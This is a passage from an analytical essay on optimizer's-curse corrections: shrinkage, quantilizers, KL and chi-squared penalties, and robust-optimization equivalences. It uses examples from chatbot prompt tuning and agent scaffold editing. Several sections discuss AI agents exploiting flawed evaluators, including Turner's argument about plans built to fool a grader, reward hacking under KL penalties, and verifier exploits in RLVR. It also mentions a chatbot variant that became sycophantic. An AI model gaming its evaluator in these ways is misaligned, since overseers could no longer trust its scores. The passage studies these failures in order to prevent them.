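A quantilizer's results depend heavily on q, and *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the quantilizer suddenly fails. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* takes its quantilizing agent's threshold as given and leaves open how the agent could adjust it.

Jeremy Gillen proposed in 2023 to derive q from a measured bound on the estimates' errors. In the simplest case, which Taylor had already worked out, the absolute error averages at most k under the reference. Under a quantilizer it then averages at most k/q, so

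average true value ≥ average estimate − k/q

and the best q is the one that makes the right-hand side largest. This removes Carey's difficulty with hidden benefits, because absolute errors cannot cancel. For the shop, the best q is 0.15 if k is $1,000. If k is $3,000, it rises to 0.6, and if k is only $100, the shop can simply maximize.

Gillen's own version replaces the single estimate with a probability distribution over each action's possible true values. The developer measures how well this distribution predicts outcomes under the reference, then considers every set of true values that would be consistent with that accuracy after the change in behavior. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case across these sets. This policy is often a quantilizer, but where the estimates are too uncertain, it also leaves out the highest-ranked actions.

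Gillen would obtain the bound by testing on reference actions that were not used to fit the estimates. This works well for frequent, moderate errors, but bounding the rate of rare disasters takes far more tests. If 300 reference actions cause no catastrophe, the true rate could still be 1% at the 95% confidence level, and the guarantee for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then allow a catastrophe every time. To guarantee with the same confidence that this quantilizer causes a catastrophe at most 1% of the time, the developer would need about 30,000 tests with no catastrophe.

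## Agents choosing among plans

Developers now use AI agents to improve other AI systems by trial and error. An agent edits a prompt, a program or a workflow, tests the new versions, keeps the one that scores best and starts again from there. Each round is a choice among noisy estimates, so the winner's measured gain tends to be too large, and these errors accumulate when a developer adds up the gains from many rounds.

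### Eight rounds of edits to a chatbot

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe such a system at Slingshot AI, the company behind a mental health chatbot called Ash. A team of AI agents goes through thousands of recent conversations, runs code to find common problems, and proposes new versions of the chatbot's instructions, which clinical experts review. The company then tests up to three new versions on random groups of users for about 48 hours, while another group gets the current version. It adopts the version that most increases next-day retention, the share of users who come back the following day, or keeps the current version if none beats it.

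In eight rounds, the company adopted seven new versions. Chaining their measured gains gives a total improvement of 29.4%. To correct this figure, Zhu and colleagues used empirical Bayes, with a prior fitted to all 19 versions the company had tested. They estimated that the true effects averaged 1.02%, with a standard deviation of 1.88 percentage points. The typical standard error of a measured gain was 3.05 points, so most of the variation in measured gains was noise.

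| Round | Measured gain | Standard error | Weight w | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.91% | 5.00 | 0.12 | 1.63% |
| 5 | 5.12% | 2.43 | 0.37 | 2.56% |
| 8 | 6.53% | 3.07 | 0.27 | 2.53% |

Chaining the seven corrected gains gives a total of 13.2%, less than half the original figure, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. As a check, Zhu and colleagues simulated the selection process many times to estimate how much it inflates each winner's estimate. Subtracting that inflation gave a total of 11.1%.

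The corrected figure depends heavily on the prior's mean. With the same weights, shrinking toward zero instead of 1.02% would give a total of only 7.7%. The mean comes from 19 noisy results, so its standard error is roughly 0.8 points. The published interval doesn't include this uncertainty, an omission that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge but consider minor. A rough calculation that includes it widens the interval to about 1% to 27%, so the edits probably helped, but it is much less clear by how much.

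Retention across the whole app rose 13.7% over the same period. Zhu and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because the company was also making other changes to the app.

Shrinkage corrected the forecast here and had no effect on the choices, since the company adopted whichever version had the largest measured gain.

### Testing the winner again

The company could also have given each winner to a new group of users and counted only the second result. As with sample splitting, the new estimate is unbiased and needs no prior, but it is a single noisy measurement. With the typical figures from the chatbot, the three options compare as follows, if the prior is right:

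| Estimate of the winner's gain | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Second test alone | 3.05 |
| First test, shrunk | 1.60 |
| Average of both tests, shrunk | 1.42 |

Shrinking the first result is almost twice as accurate as running a second test, and it requires no further testing. With ten times as many users, the advantage nearly disappears. The second test would typically be off by 0.96 points and the shrunken first result by 0.86. A second test is more useful when the developer doubts the prior, since it can show that the shrunken forecasts are wrong.

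Slingshot's procedure already includes some retesting. Every round compares the current version with its challengers on newly randomized users, so a lucky score in one round doesn't carry over to the next. But the company's policy is not to keep people on a version it believes is worse, so it has no group of users still on the original instructions and can't measure the total gain directly.

Zhu and colleagues also ran their system on standard benchmarks, where it keeps the current prompt unless a new one scores higher. They write that this rule ensures the prompt never regresses, which is true of its measured score, but a prompt that scores higher by luck can still replace a better one. On a task of labeling financial terms, the agents' prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens as they added rules. It had the highest accuracy on the training examples, but its accuracy on new examples was 76.5%,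 compared with 77.5% for a simpler random search.

### Predicting an edit's effect before testing it

In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) start from Smith and Winkler's problem and try to make an agent better at telling real improvements from lucky results. The agent edits a scaffold, the program around a language model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory, but does not change the model.

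The agent keeps a written list of beliefs about how the system responds to edits. Each belief is a claim that a test could refute, with the conditions under which it applies, a confidence level, and the evidence for and against it. In each round, the agent:

1. compares its previous prediction with the results, task by task, and revises the beliefs involved
2. chooses an edit that either tests an uncertain belief or makes use of a well-supported one
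3. writes down which tasks the edit should help and why, before making the change.

In one run on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools, the agent predicted that answering from a short summary would keep useful evidence from getting lost in long histories and raise the success rate on those tasks by at least 10 percentage points. The edit fixed five tasks but broke four others, because the summary step also replaced correct answers. In the next round, the agent used the summary only when the main answer was missing. This fixed five more tasks and broke none, which raised the success rate from 45% to 57.5%.

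A total score would have shown the first edit as a gain of one task, which could easily be luck. The prediction showed the agent that the edit had worked where expected and that something else had gone wrong.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with an otherwise identical agent that kept no list of beliefs. Both agents could read all the earlier results. The agent with the list did better on all five benchmarks, both on the training tasks, which guided its edits, and on new tasks. On GAIA, it led by 15.0 percentage points on the training tasks and 15.2 on new ones. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it led by 2.5 points on the training tasks and 2.2 on new ones. The 2.2-point lead is about three more successes in 132 attempts, which is weak evidence of any difference.

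Both agents scored lower on new tasks than in training, and the drop was about the same for both on these two benchmarks. So the list of beliefs seems to have helped the agent find better edits, but there is no sign that it made the winning score less inflated. Both agents still chose the version with the highest training score, with no discount for noise.

Separate evidence suggests that the lists contain useful information. Chen and colleagues gave the finished lists to another model and had it predict which types of question an edit would help or hurt. It predicted better with these lists than with no list or with lists of the same form whose claims were false.

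The study also shows a limit of testing on fresh data. On the two memory benchmarks, Chen and colleagues tested each agent's three best versions on the new questions and reported the best result, which reintroduces selection. On the benchmark with 400 test questions, picking the best would add about 2 points if the three versions were equally good, succeeded about half the time and had independent errors. The actual effect is probably smaller because all three answered the same questions. Both agents got the same advantage, so the comparison between them is still fair.

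The other limit is that fresh tasks reveal only problems that occur under the test conditions. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps, the winning scaffold put all its notes back into the language model's input at every step, which worked on new tasks with the original model. When Chen and colleagues switched to a model that writes more, the notes outgrew the space available. At the highest effort setting, the scaffold gave no output on 99 of 372 tasks and succeeded on 51.6%, compared with 68.5% for the scaffold from the agent without a list.

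### A book and a hundred widgets

The agents discussed so far choose among a few dozen versions that they have tested. An agent that plans ahead may instead consider thousands of plans and judge them only by their predicted results. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner used a raffle to show how having many options can lead to a worse choice. The winner may take either a book worth 10 or one of many widgets worth 1 each. The errors in the winner's estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget.

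With 100 widgets, the best-looking one appears to be worth about 11 on average. Someone who trusts the estimates will take a widget 13% of the time when there are ten, 68% when there are 100, and over 99% when there are 1,000. Each extra widget makes the choice worse on average, even though the person is free to decline it.

Shrinkage fixes this if the winner knows the sizes of the errors and has a suitable prior. The true values of the 101 prizes average about 1.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. With a normal prior that has this mean and standard deviation, w is 0.44 for the book and 0.05 for a widget. If the book's estimate is 10, its posterior mean is 5.0. If the best widget's estimate is 11, its posterior mean is 1.6, and its estimate would have to exceed 80 to overtake the book. The winner therefore correctly chooses the book, although the forecast of its value is too low because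 a prize worth 10 is almost impossible under this prior.

Knowing the sizes of the errors is not enough. With a prior so wide that prizes worth 100 seem ordinary, w would be above 0.99 for both kinds of prize. The estimates would hardly change, so the winner would still choose widgets.

### An agent that looks for mistakes

In the raffle, the errors are random. The widgets are unrelated to the winner's blind spots, and a cleverer winner would not pick a more overrated widget. Turner's stronger argument is about agents for which the errors aren't random. In the designs he considers, one part of an AI system proposes plans, another part evaluates them, and the first part's only aim is to get high evaluations. The evaluator could be a trained model, a simulated person or a formula. Such an agent has a reason to find plans that the evaluator overrates, and it gets better at this as it becomes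 more capable.

Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. Suppose she could make him care about plans that she would *rate* as hard work, or make him care about hard work itself. At first, both versions of the boy behave the same. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near him. The boy who cares about ratings learns this and starts spending more time at the gym. As he gets smarter, he finds more of her mistakes, until he discovers some strange argument or pattern of scribbles that makes her give him an absurdly high rating. The boy who cares about hard work has no reason to exploit her mistakes.

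Suppose an evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point on ordinary plans, but there is one plan in a billion that it overrates by 100 points. An agent that scores 1,000 random plans has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding such a plan. An agent that understands how the evaluator works might construct one directly. The evaluator is equally accurate on typical plans in both cases, but the second agent is far more likely to produce a plan with a 100-point error.

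Even a million tests on random plans would have only about a 0.1% chance of including one that fools the evaluator, so the developer would conclude that the errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 1, w would be one half. Shrinkage would then reduce a false score of 100 to 50, which would still be higher than the score of any plan that doesn't fool the evaluator.

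With a better prior, the agent could reject a score of 100, since honest plans almost never get one. But if the agent aims for the corrected score, the correction becomes part of the evaluator. The agent has a reason to look for plans that get past the correction, such as one that tricks the evaluator into scoring it only a few points too high. Turner makes this objection to adding a second checker, which the agent could also trick. When a commenter suggested using a large group of evaluators and choosing plans they agree on, he replied that the agent would still be trying to trick each of them.

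Turner adds that an agent can find such plans by searching widely enough. If it can take any of ten actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. An agent that scores them all and picks the highest will find the plan whose score is most inflated by the evaluator's errors, even if it never set out to exploit them. He thinks simple goals would not make the problem much easier, because an evaluator for petting dogs would need to be correct about every possible plan, just like an evaluator for human welfare.

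### Where the plans come from

Turner instead proposes training an agent to care about the goal itself and letting that determine which plans it thinks of. In his sketch, an agent that wants to make diamonds starts with an empty plan and generates five small changes to it. It adopts the first change that it expects to lead to more diamonds, then repeats the process, without ever searching the space of all plans.

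This agent can also predict the results of its own thinking. It would expect that searching for plans that fool its own judgment would produce no diamonds, so it has a reason not to search for them. It can still make mistakes without trying to, just as a person in a bad mood might underrate a good research project.

Turner argues that such an agent wouldn't need perfect values. He cares about his brother in an ordinary, imperfect way, and he doesn't expect that becoming much smarter would lead him to ruin his brother's life.

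Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted the warning about evaluators but argued in the comments that the alternative has a similar problem, because training might produce a value slightly different from the intended one. The mother's son might learn to love a challenge, and so take harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. A trainer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones might reward the AI for making pictures. The AI would plan skillfully for the wrong thing, without having tricked anyone. Shah agreed that values don't have to be perfect, but he wanted to know how training would make them good enough.

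Turner had pointed out that people usually consider only two or three plans. Shah replied that considering so few doesn't make an agent safe, because the plans are not random and it matters how the agent generated them. Choosing among three random plans inflates the winner's estimate by 0.85 standard deviations, as in Smith and Winkler's first example. If each of the three is already the best of a million by the same evaluation, the inflation is about 5 standard deviations, because almost all of the selection happens before the agent compares the final three.

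Shah considered several ways the generator might make an agent safer. It could stay close to plans that people have already tried, which resembles sampling from a trusted distribution, as a quantilizer does. He thought this would help for a while, but that people would eventually want new kinds of plans. The generator could instead draw from a set of safe plans, but someone would have to specify that set. Or it could select only weakly, which would probably make the AI less capable.

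The two also disagreed about Turner's sketch. Shah saw an agent that generates changes and keeps those predicted to yield more diamonds, which looked to him like another agent optimizing an evaluation. Turner replied that training would make the generators differ. An agent that earned its rewards by making diamonds would have learned ways to make diamonds, while one that earned them by getting high ratings would have learned tricks that work on the rater. He admitted he had no exact definition of the agents he was warning against. Shah answered that the argument for safety then depends on how training goes, which was his original question.

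Shah also thought that a flawed evaluator could be safe to use if the agent could not exploit its flaws. The evaluator could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself. Turner expected that as agents became more capable, they would manage to exploit the evaluator anyway.

Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that a limited search protects even people. People consider few plans, but they still join cults and invent destructive ideologies, sometimes while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society would have many more chances to come up with a harmful idea that seemed good to it. Turner replied that in most of these cases, other people were deliberately spreading the ideas.

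Turner's distinction holds up better than his solution. Whether an agent is looking for an evaluator's mistakes determines whether statistics from ordinary plans are informative about the plan it picks. But Shah is right that counting the plans at the final step can't show whether the agent is looking for mistakes, because that depends on what training or earlier search has already selected for.

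The same question arises for agents that edit scaffolds. The list of beliefs in Chen and colleagues' method includes notes on where the benchmark's grader is unreliable. The researchers intend these notes to help the agent interpret its scores, but an agent that optimized only for its score could use them to find weaknesses in the grader. The method does forbid code that treats particular test tasks differently.

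### Better decisions, worse quarters

A system can exploit a flawed evaluation without knowing about the flaw, because training reinforces whatever scores well. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) gives an example from a simulated business, in which a language model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning it checks the records, compares suppliers' prices and places orders.

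The researchers first tried to train one small skill, restocking onions after the shelves were empty. They scored each morning's decision separately against a fixed buying rule. Training reliably raised this score, but the business's value after 90 days fell, and the gains did not carry over to other stores.

The score for a single decision left out its effects on other products and later days. Suppliers charge fees on orders below a minimum weight, so the cost of ordering onions depends on what else is on the truck. Stock that arrives today may spoil next week. Money spent on onions is not available for emergency purchases when a customer's order falls short. The score rewarded large orders of single items, and in early prototypes the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a quarter for lack of room.

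Discounting for noise would not have fixed this. Suppose the model can place one of three orders, with these results:

| Order | Score for the decision | Costs left out | Effect on the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $100 | $20 | $80 |
| Medium | $150 | $50 | $100 |
| Large | $200 | $180 | $20 |

If the three scores are equally reliable, neither shrinkage nor a lower confidence bound changes their ranking, so the large order still comes first. Repeating the test on new mornings makes the score more precise, but it still omits some costs. The developer needs information about those costs to correct the ranking.

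Slingshot's retention measure has a similar weakness. The company cares about users' mental health, but symptoms change too slowly to measure in a 48-hour test. In the fourth round, one version of the chatbot had an acceptable retention result, but 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the current version. The company found this through a separate check for sycophancy and rejected the version. Shrinking the retention figure could not have revealed the problem.

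Bansal and colleagues fixed their measure by scoring the whole quarter, so that fees, spoiled stock and refused deliveries all reduced the reward. The final accounts also subtracted stock unlikely to sell in time and the expected loss from customers who had cut their orders, so that a model could not raise its profit by delaying costs until after day 90.

They then trained a model by having it take over recorded quarters at a point between days 60 and 85, and rewarding it when it finished with more profit than the original run. On a business it had not seen in training, the model lost an average of $4,495 per quarter over 12 quarters, compared with $5,984 for the same model without this training. The number of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three to one.

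The average improvement was $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133. Scoring the whole quarter measured the right quantity, but with more noise than the previous score, which had measured the wrong one. Shrinkage can correct for that noise. For example, if the true effects of such training runs averaged zero with a standard deviation of $1,000, the best estimate of this improvement would be about $650.

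## Where the corrections coincide and where they differ

The corrections come from fields that use different examples, so it helps to compare them on a single choice. Suppose a decision-maker has to choose among three options whose true values are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 1% | 29% | 70% |
| Estimate | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
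| Standard deviation of the error | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A has by far the highest estimate, but that estimate is unreliable and the reference almost never chooses A. The next table shows each rule's choice with these numbers, and again after a retest of A leaves its estimate at 3.0 and reduces the standard deviation of its error to 0.1. The chi-squared rule's penalty is half the chi-squared divergence, as in InferenceTimePessimism.

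| Rule | Choice at first | Expected true value | Choice after the retest | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | A | 0.60 | A | 2.97 |
| Shrinkage | B | 0.80 | A | 2.97 |
| Estimate − 1 SD | A | 0.60 | A | 2.97 |
| Estimate − 2 SDs | B | 0.80 | A | 2.97 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 56% A, 30% B, 14% C | 0.60 | the same | 1.92 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.5 | 6% A, 60% B, 34% C | 0.58 | the same | 0.73 |
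| Quantilizer, q = 0.3 | 3% A, 97% B | 0.79 | the same | 0.87 |

No other rule can have a higher expected value than shrinkage in this table, because the expected values come from the same prior that shrinkage uses. Its posterior means are initially 0.60, 0.80 and 0.19.

The two lower bounds lead to different choices because they deduct different multiples of the error. A has the highest bound when the multiple is below 1.33, B when it is between 1.33 and 2.67, and C when it is larger. No single multiple reproduces the deductions made by shrinkage, which are 1.2 standard deviations for A, 0.4 for B and almost nothing for C, because shrinkage also deducts more when the estimate is further from the prior mean.

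The settings of the other three rules are just as arbitrary, but tuning them doesn't remove the differences. No β makes the KL rule choose B more than 43% of the time, because when the penalty is weak enough to shift most of the probability away from C, the exponential weighting already shifts some of it to A. The chi-squared rule can choose B 89% of the time, at β = 0.26. The two rules nearly agree when the penalty is strong, and at β = 10 both give A 1%, B 31% and C 68%. Near the reference, the KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence, so the penalties are almost the same there.

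None of these three rules reacts to the retest. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) gives a general formula that explains why. If the penalty is β times the reference average of some convex function f of the density ratio, then, under some conditions on f, the best policy has

density ratio = g((estimate − λ)/β)

where g is the inverse of the derivative of f and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For KL, g is an exponential. For chi-squared, it is a straight line, cut off at zero. A quantilizer corresponds to a step from 0 to 1/q. The reliability of an estimate appears nowhere in the formula, so at a fixed strength no penalty of this type can take it into account. *GARDO* (2025), a study of diffusion models (a type of image generator), traces reward hacking under a KL penalty to this.

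### A prior over values and a prior over actions

The prior in shrinkage describes how much each option is worth, while the prior in the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty describes how often someone takes it. An option could be chosen rarely because it is bad, because it is expensive to try, or because nobody has thought of it.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) criticizes a popular framework that treats exponentiated rewards as probabilities that an action is optimal, arguing that the resulting "posterior" is generally not closely related to the probability, given the data, that an action is best. In our example, the probabilities of being best are about 41% for A, 55% for B and 4% for C before the retest. After it, A is almost certainly the best. The KL rule gives 56% to A, 30% to B and 14% to C both before and after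 the retest.

One of their examples has a safe action that gives a reward of 1, a risky action that either always gives 2 or always gives −2, and many others that give slightly less than 1. Suppose there are 100 actions and the two cases are equally likely. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the exponential rule tries the risky action 0.4% of the time, although it has a 50% chance of being the best. An agent with many rounds ahead should try it once to learn which case holds. An agent with only one round should take the safe action, which the rule does 1% of the time. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) repeats the criticism and says that ignoring this uncertainty can make the posteriors "arbitrarily poor".

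The two priors lead to similar choices when the rare options are also the badly measured ones. This happens naturally if the data come from the reference itself. Suppose the estimates rest on N past decisions, each outcome has noise with standard deviation s, and the reference took option x in a share π₀(x) of the decisions. The error variance of x is then s²/(N × π₀(x)), and its shrinkage weight is

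w = π₀(x)/(π₀(x) + s²/(Nτ²))

where τ² is the variance of the true values, here 1. The weight now depends on the option only through its reference probability. With N = 100 and s = 2, the errors of A, B and C have standard deviations of 2.0, 0.37 and 0.24, close to those in the table.

In this situation a chi-squared penalty is also a lower confidence bound. If the errors are independent, the average estimate under a policy π has the variance

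Σ π(x)² × s²/(N × π₀(x)) = s² × C/N

where C is the policy's average density ratio, or its chi-squared divergence plus 1. Subtracting a multiple of the standard error therefore means subtracting a multiple of √C. Huang and colleagues make a related point when they write that the chi-squared divergence, unlike KL, measures how far a reward model's accuracy under the reference carries over to a new policy. Applied to whole policies, a lower bound can also favor a mixture, because independent errors partly cancel.

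This link no longer holds after the retest, which lowers the standard error of always choosing A from 2.0 to 0.1 but leaves that policy's chi-squared divergence at 99. Reducing the error that much would take about 400 tries at the same noise level, made outside the reference's normal behavior.

The option a reference takes most often can also be poorly measured, and staying close to the reference does not protect against errors in what it usually does. A hospital, for example, may give most of its patients a treatment whose results it hardly records. To represent this, suppose A and C swap reference probabilities, so that the reference takes A, the poorly measured option, 70% of the time. With the other settings unchanged, the KL rule now chooses A 99% of the time, and the chi-squared rule and the quantilizer always choose it. Shrinkage and the two-SD bound still pick B.

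### Which errors each limit covers

Write u(x) for the amount by which the estimate overrates option x, which is negative if the estimate is too low. Someone who can say which errors are possible can find the largest average of u that a policy could suffer, subtract it from the policy's average estimate, and choose the policy with the best result. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) proves that preparing for the worst reward in a given set is always the same as adding a penalty of this kind. Four familiar rules follow from four assumptions about the errors:

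| Errors considered possible | Largest average error under π | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each option overrated by at most k of its own standard deviations | k × average standard deviation under π | Lower confidence bound |
| exp(u/β) averages at most 1 under the reference | β × KL divergence | KL penalty |
| u² averages at most ε² under the reference | ε × √C | Chi-squared penalty |
| u is never negative and averages at most k under the reference | k × highest density ratio | Cap on the density ratio |

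Shrinkage is not in the table because it subtracts the error to be expected, given the estimate, instead of the largest possible one.

The KL row follows from the variational formula for KL divergence. For any function F of the options, the average of F under π, minus the KL divergence, is the average under π of log(exp(F) × π₀/π). An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, so this is at most the logarithm of the average of exp(F) under π₀. Setting F to u/β and multiplying by β gives

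average u under π ≤ β × KL(π, π₀) + β × log(average of exp(u/β) under π₀)

If the last average is at most 1, the final term is zero or negative, and the penalty covers the whole error.

The chi-squared row gives the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from the analysis of best-of-N sampling. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) states both inequalities. *Correlated Proxies* uses a penalty of this square-root form, while Huang and colleagues penalize C itself. The density-ratio row gives the quantilizer's guarantee.

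The three limits on departure require different conditions on the tails of the errors. A cap works if the errors have a finite average. Chi-squared requires a finite average square, and KL requires a finite average exponential, which heavy-tailed errors don't have. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reference's rewards have light tails, a policy's average reward approaches the reference's as the KL divergence goes to zero. They note that a language model with a limited context has only finitely many possible inputs, so strictly speaking its rewards can't be heavy-tailed. Their average exponential is then finite but may be so large that the bound is useless. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) develops bounds for heavy-tailed rewards.

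The limits differ even for an error of bounded size, if it is rare enough. Suppose a score misses one particular flaw, and each limit is just loose enough to allow sampling from the top tenth of the reference. The limits are then a KL divergence of 2.3, a chi-squared divergence of 9, and a density ratio of 10. The table shows how often a policy within each limit could produce the flaw.

| How often the reference produces the flaw | KL limit | Chi-squared limit | Ratio limit |
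|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 20% | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| 1 in a billion | 13% | 0.009% | 0.000001% |

Making the flaw a thousand times rarer reduces the worst case by a factor of 1,000 under a ratio limit, about 32 under a chi-squared limit, and much less under a KL limit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyzes training against automatic checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers, concludes that a KL limit keeps such exploits rare only if both the limit and the reference's rate of exploits are small. For the one-in-a-million flaw, tightening the KL limit to 0.1 would lower the 20% to about 1%.

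The same study examines the gradient penalty that Ackermann and colleagues tested. The argument for that penalty assumes continuous actions and a smoothly changing true reward. Without these assumptions, a small gradient means only that small changes to the model hardly affect its reward.

### The adversary inside a penalty

In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) start from a penalty and work out which errors it guards against. They describe training with a penalty as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imagined adversary then changes the rewards to hurt that policy as much as possible. The type and strength of the penalty determine which changes the adversary can make. The policy earns at least its penalized score under any of these changes.

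For a KL penalty, the set is the one in the table above, and the adversary's best move is to lower the reward of each option by β × log(density ratio). It lowers the options that the policy has made more common and raises the ones it has made less common. It has to do both, since exp(u/β) can't average 1 or less if the options are overrated on average. Here are the worst cases for the two penalties in our example:

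| Amount by which the estimate is too high | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for the KL policy | 2.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Worst case for the chi-squared policy | 2.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Subtracting the KL row from the estimates makes every option worth 0.99, which is also the policy's penalized score. Subtracting the chi-squared row does the same at 0.66. After the adversary's change, the agent therefore has no reason to prefer any option. Brekelmans and colleagues confirm this in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for each step into water. They also show that a stronger penalty guards against larger changes but lowers the penalized score.

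The adversary's worst case for A is 2.0 both before and after the retest. Before the retest, this is one standard deviation of A's real error, which is reasonable to guard against, but afterward it is 20 standard deviations.

### Is the equivalence too easy?

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen proposed deriving q from measured errors. A commenter objected that almost any sensible form of regularization is optimal for some robust problem. If so, proving this of a particular penalty is no reason to use it. The commenter would rather ask which penalties match the robust problems people want solved.

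The objection is correct but limited. A rule that deducts 3 points from every option whose name begins with A is optimal if such options are always overrated by 3 points. In our example, it picks B at first, which is the best choice, and still picks B after the retest. O'Donoghue and colleagues cite a similar Bayesian result, Abraham Wald's theorem that any worst-case solution is also the best average-case solution under some prior, provided no other rule is at least as good in every case and better in some.

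The same penalty can correspond to several sets of errors. Brekelmans and colleagues tie the errors of different options together, while *Twice regularized MDPs* limits each option's error separately, yet both arrive at the same KL-penalized objective. Rewarding entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, produces the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, because the two objectives differ only by a constant. But that constant changes the set of errors. The entropy bonus protects only against rewards turning out higher than expected, which poses little danger. An earlier analysis based on entropy also suggested that stronger regularization could make a policy less robust, a conclusion that no longer holds once the reference is included.

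This kind of equivalence is informative only if the errors in the set resemble the real ones, and in our example they don't. The KL policy's penalized score gives a lower bound of 0.99 on its expected true value, but before the retest that value is only 0.60. The posterior means imply that A is overrated by 2.4, B by 0.2 and C by 0.01. For these errors, exp(u/β) averages 2.36 under the reference, while the set allows at most 1. Including the missing term, β × log 2.36, lowers the bound to 0.56, which does hold. After the retest, the expected true value is 1.92, so the original bound of 0.99 is far too low.

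*Correlated Proxies* is a better example of how to use the equivalence, because it assumes that the proxy and true rewards are correlated under the reference policy, which can be checked and holds in all five of its test environments. The paper rejects the common earlier assumption that the two rewards never differ by more than a fixed amount, because in realistic cases of reward hacking they can differ enormously in some situations.

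The experiments also suggest that what a penalty compares can matter more than whether it uses KL or chi-squared. One task is to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Slightly smaller doses look much like the reference policy's doses but gradually lead to dangerous glucose levels. The reference policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands). Penalties on action probabilities did no better, with −73.4 for KL and −74.8 for chi-squared. Penalties on how often the policy reached each situation and action gave −48.9 and −47.6. For a language model, where the two kinds of comparison are equivalent, the true reward was 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. The difference between KL and chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Such a small difference would be expected if the reward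 model's errors were light-tailed, as they appeared to be in the different models that Kwa and colleagues examined.

Gillen replied to the commenter that his bound has an intuitive meaning and that a developer can measure it instead of guessing. If the bound is on the average absolute error under the reference, the best policy is always a quantilizer. In our example that average is 0.24, and the best q is then 0.3, the value used in the table.

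Measuring the errors this way still misses most of what the retest revealed. A makes up 1% of the reference, so the average absolute error falls only from 0.24 to 0.23, and the best q stays at 0.3. The average squared error, which matters for chi-squared, falls from 0.14 to 0.10. The average of exp(u/β) changes much more because a single large error can dominate it. With normal errors and β = 0.5, it falls from 31 to 1.2, so a developer who tracked it would have reason to weaken the KL penalty.

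Gillen's own version uses a distribution over each option's true value instead of a single estimate. After a commenter worked through the argument, Gillen agreed that the resulting policy is like a quantilizer that ranks options by a lower bound on their value, although the bound shifts with the policy. A simple version would rank options by the estimate minus two standard deviations and keep the cap. With q = 0.3, it chooses B 97% of the time and C 3% at first, then B 97% and A 3% after the retest. It responds to the retest, but the cap keeps it from gaining much. With q = 0.01, it would always choose B at first and always A afterward, as shrinkage does. But the cap would then let A become 100 times as likely as under the reference, which is little protection if someone has misjudged the retest's reliability.

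## Can a good prior replace pessimism?

Shrinkage was unbeatable on average in the example with options A, B and C because its prior was correct by assumption. Some Bayesians draw a general lesson from cases like this, that someone with good enough beliefs has no need for pessimism. Their argument has three steps:

1. The decision-maker's beliefs capture everything they know about how estimates go wrong.
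2. The posterior mean of each option then has no bias that they could predict, even for the option that comes out on top.
3. Choosing the highest posterior mean therefore gives the most value on average, and any further caution can only lose value.

The second step follows from the first by the proof that selection does not bias posterior means, and the third follows from the second, so the argument depends almost entirely on the first step. The decision-maker might be wrong about how widely true values vary, and that can change which option is better. Suppose option A has an estimate of 3.0 with an error of 2.0, and B has an estimate of 1.0 with an error of 0.5. If true values have a standard deviation of 1, as before, A is worth 0.60 on average and B is worth 0.80. If their standard deviation is 3, A is worth 2.08 and B is worth 0.97.

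| Rule | Choice | Average loss if the true SD is 1 | If it is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage, assuming an SD of 1 | B | 0 | 1.10 |
| Shrinkage, assuming an SD of 3 | A | 0.20 | 0 |
| Estimate − 2 SDs of error | B | 0 | 1.10 |

Choosing by the lower bound beats shrinkage when the prior is too wide but never when the prior is right, and its losses can be much larger than its gains.

### When the prior leaves out the truth

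Abram Demski co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, which recommended Bayes' rule against regressional Goodhart. He withdrew that claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). The proof that Bayes' rule works assumes that the prior is correct. Many Bayesian guarantees need only realizability, the weaker assumption that at least one hypothesis in the prior is true. Demski doubts even this, because an agent is a small part of the world and the world is more complicated than any prior the agent could use.

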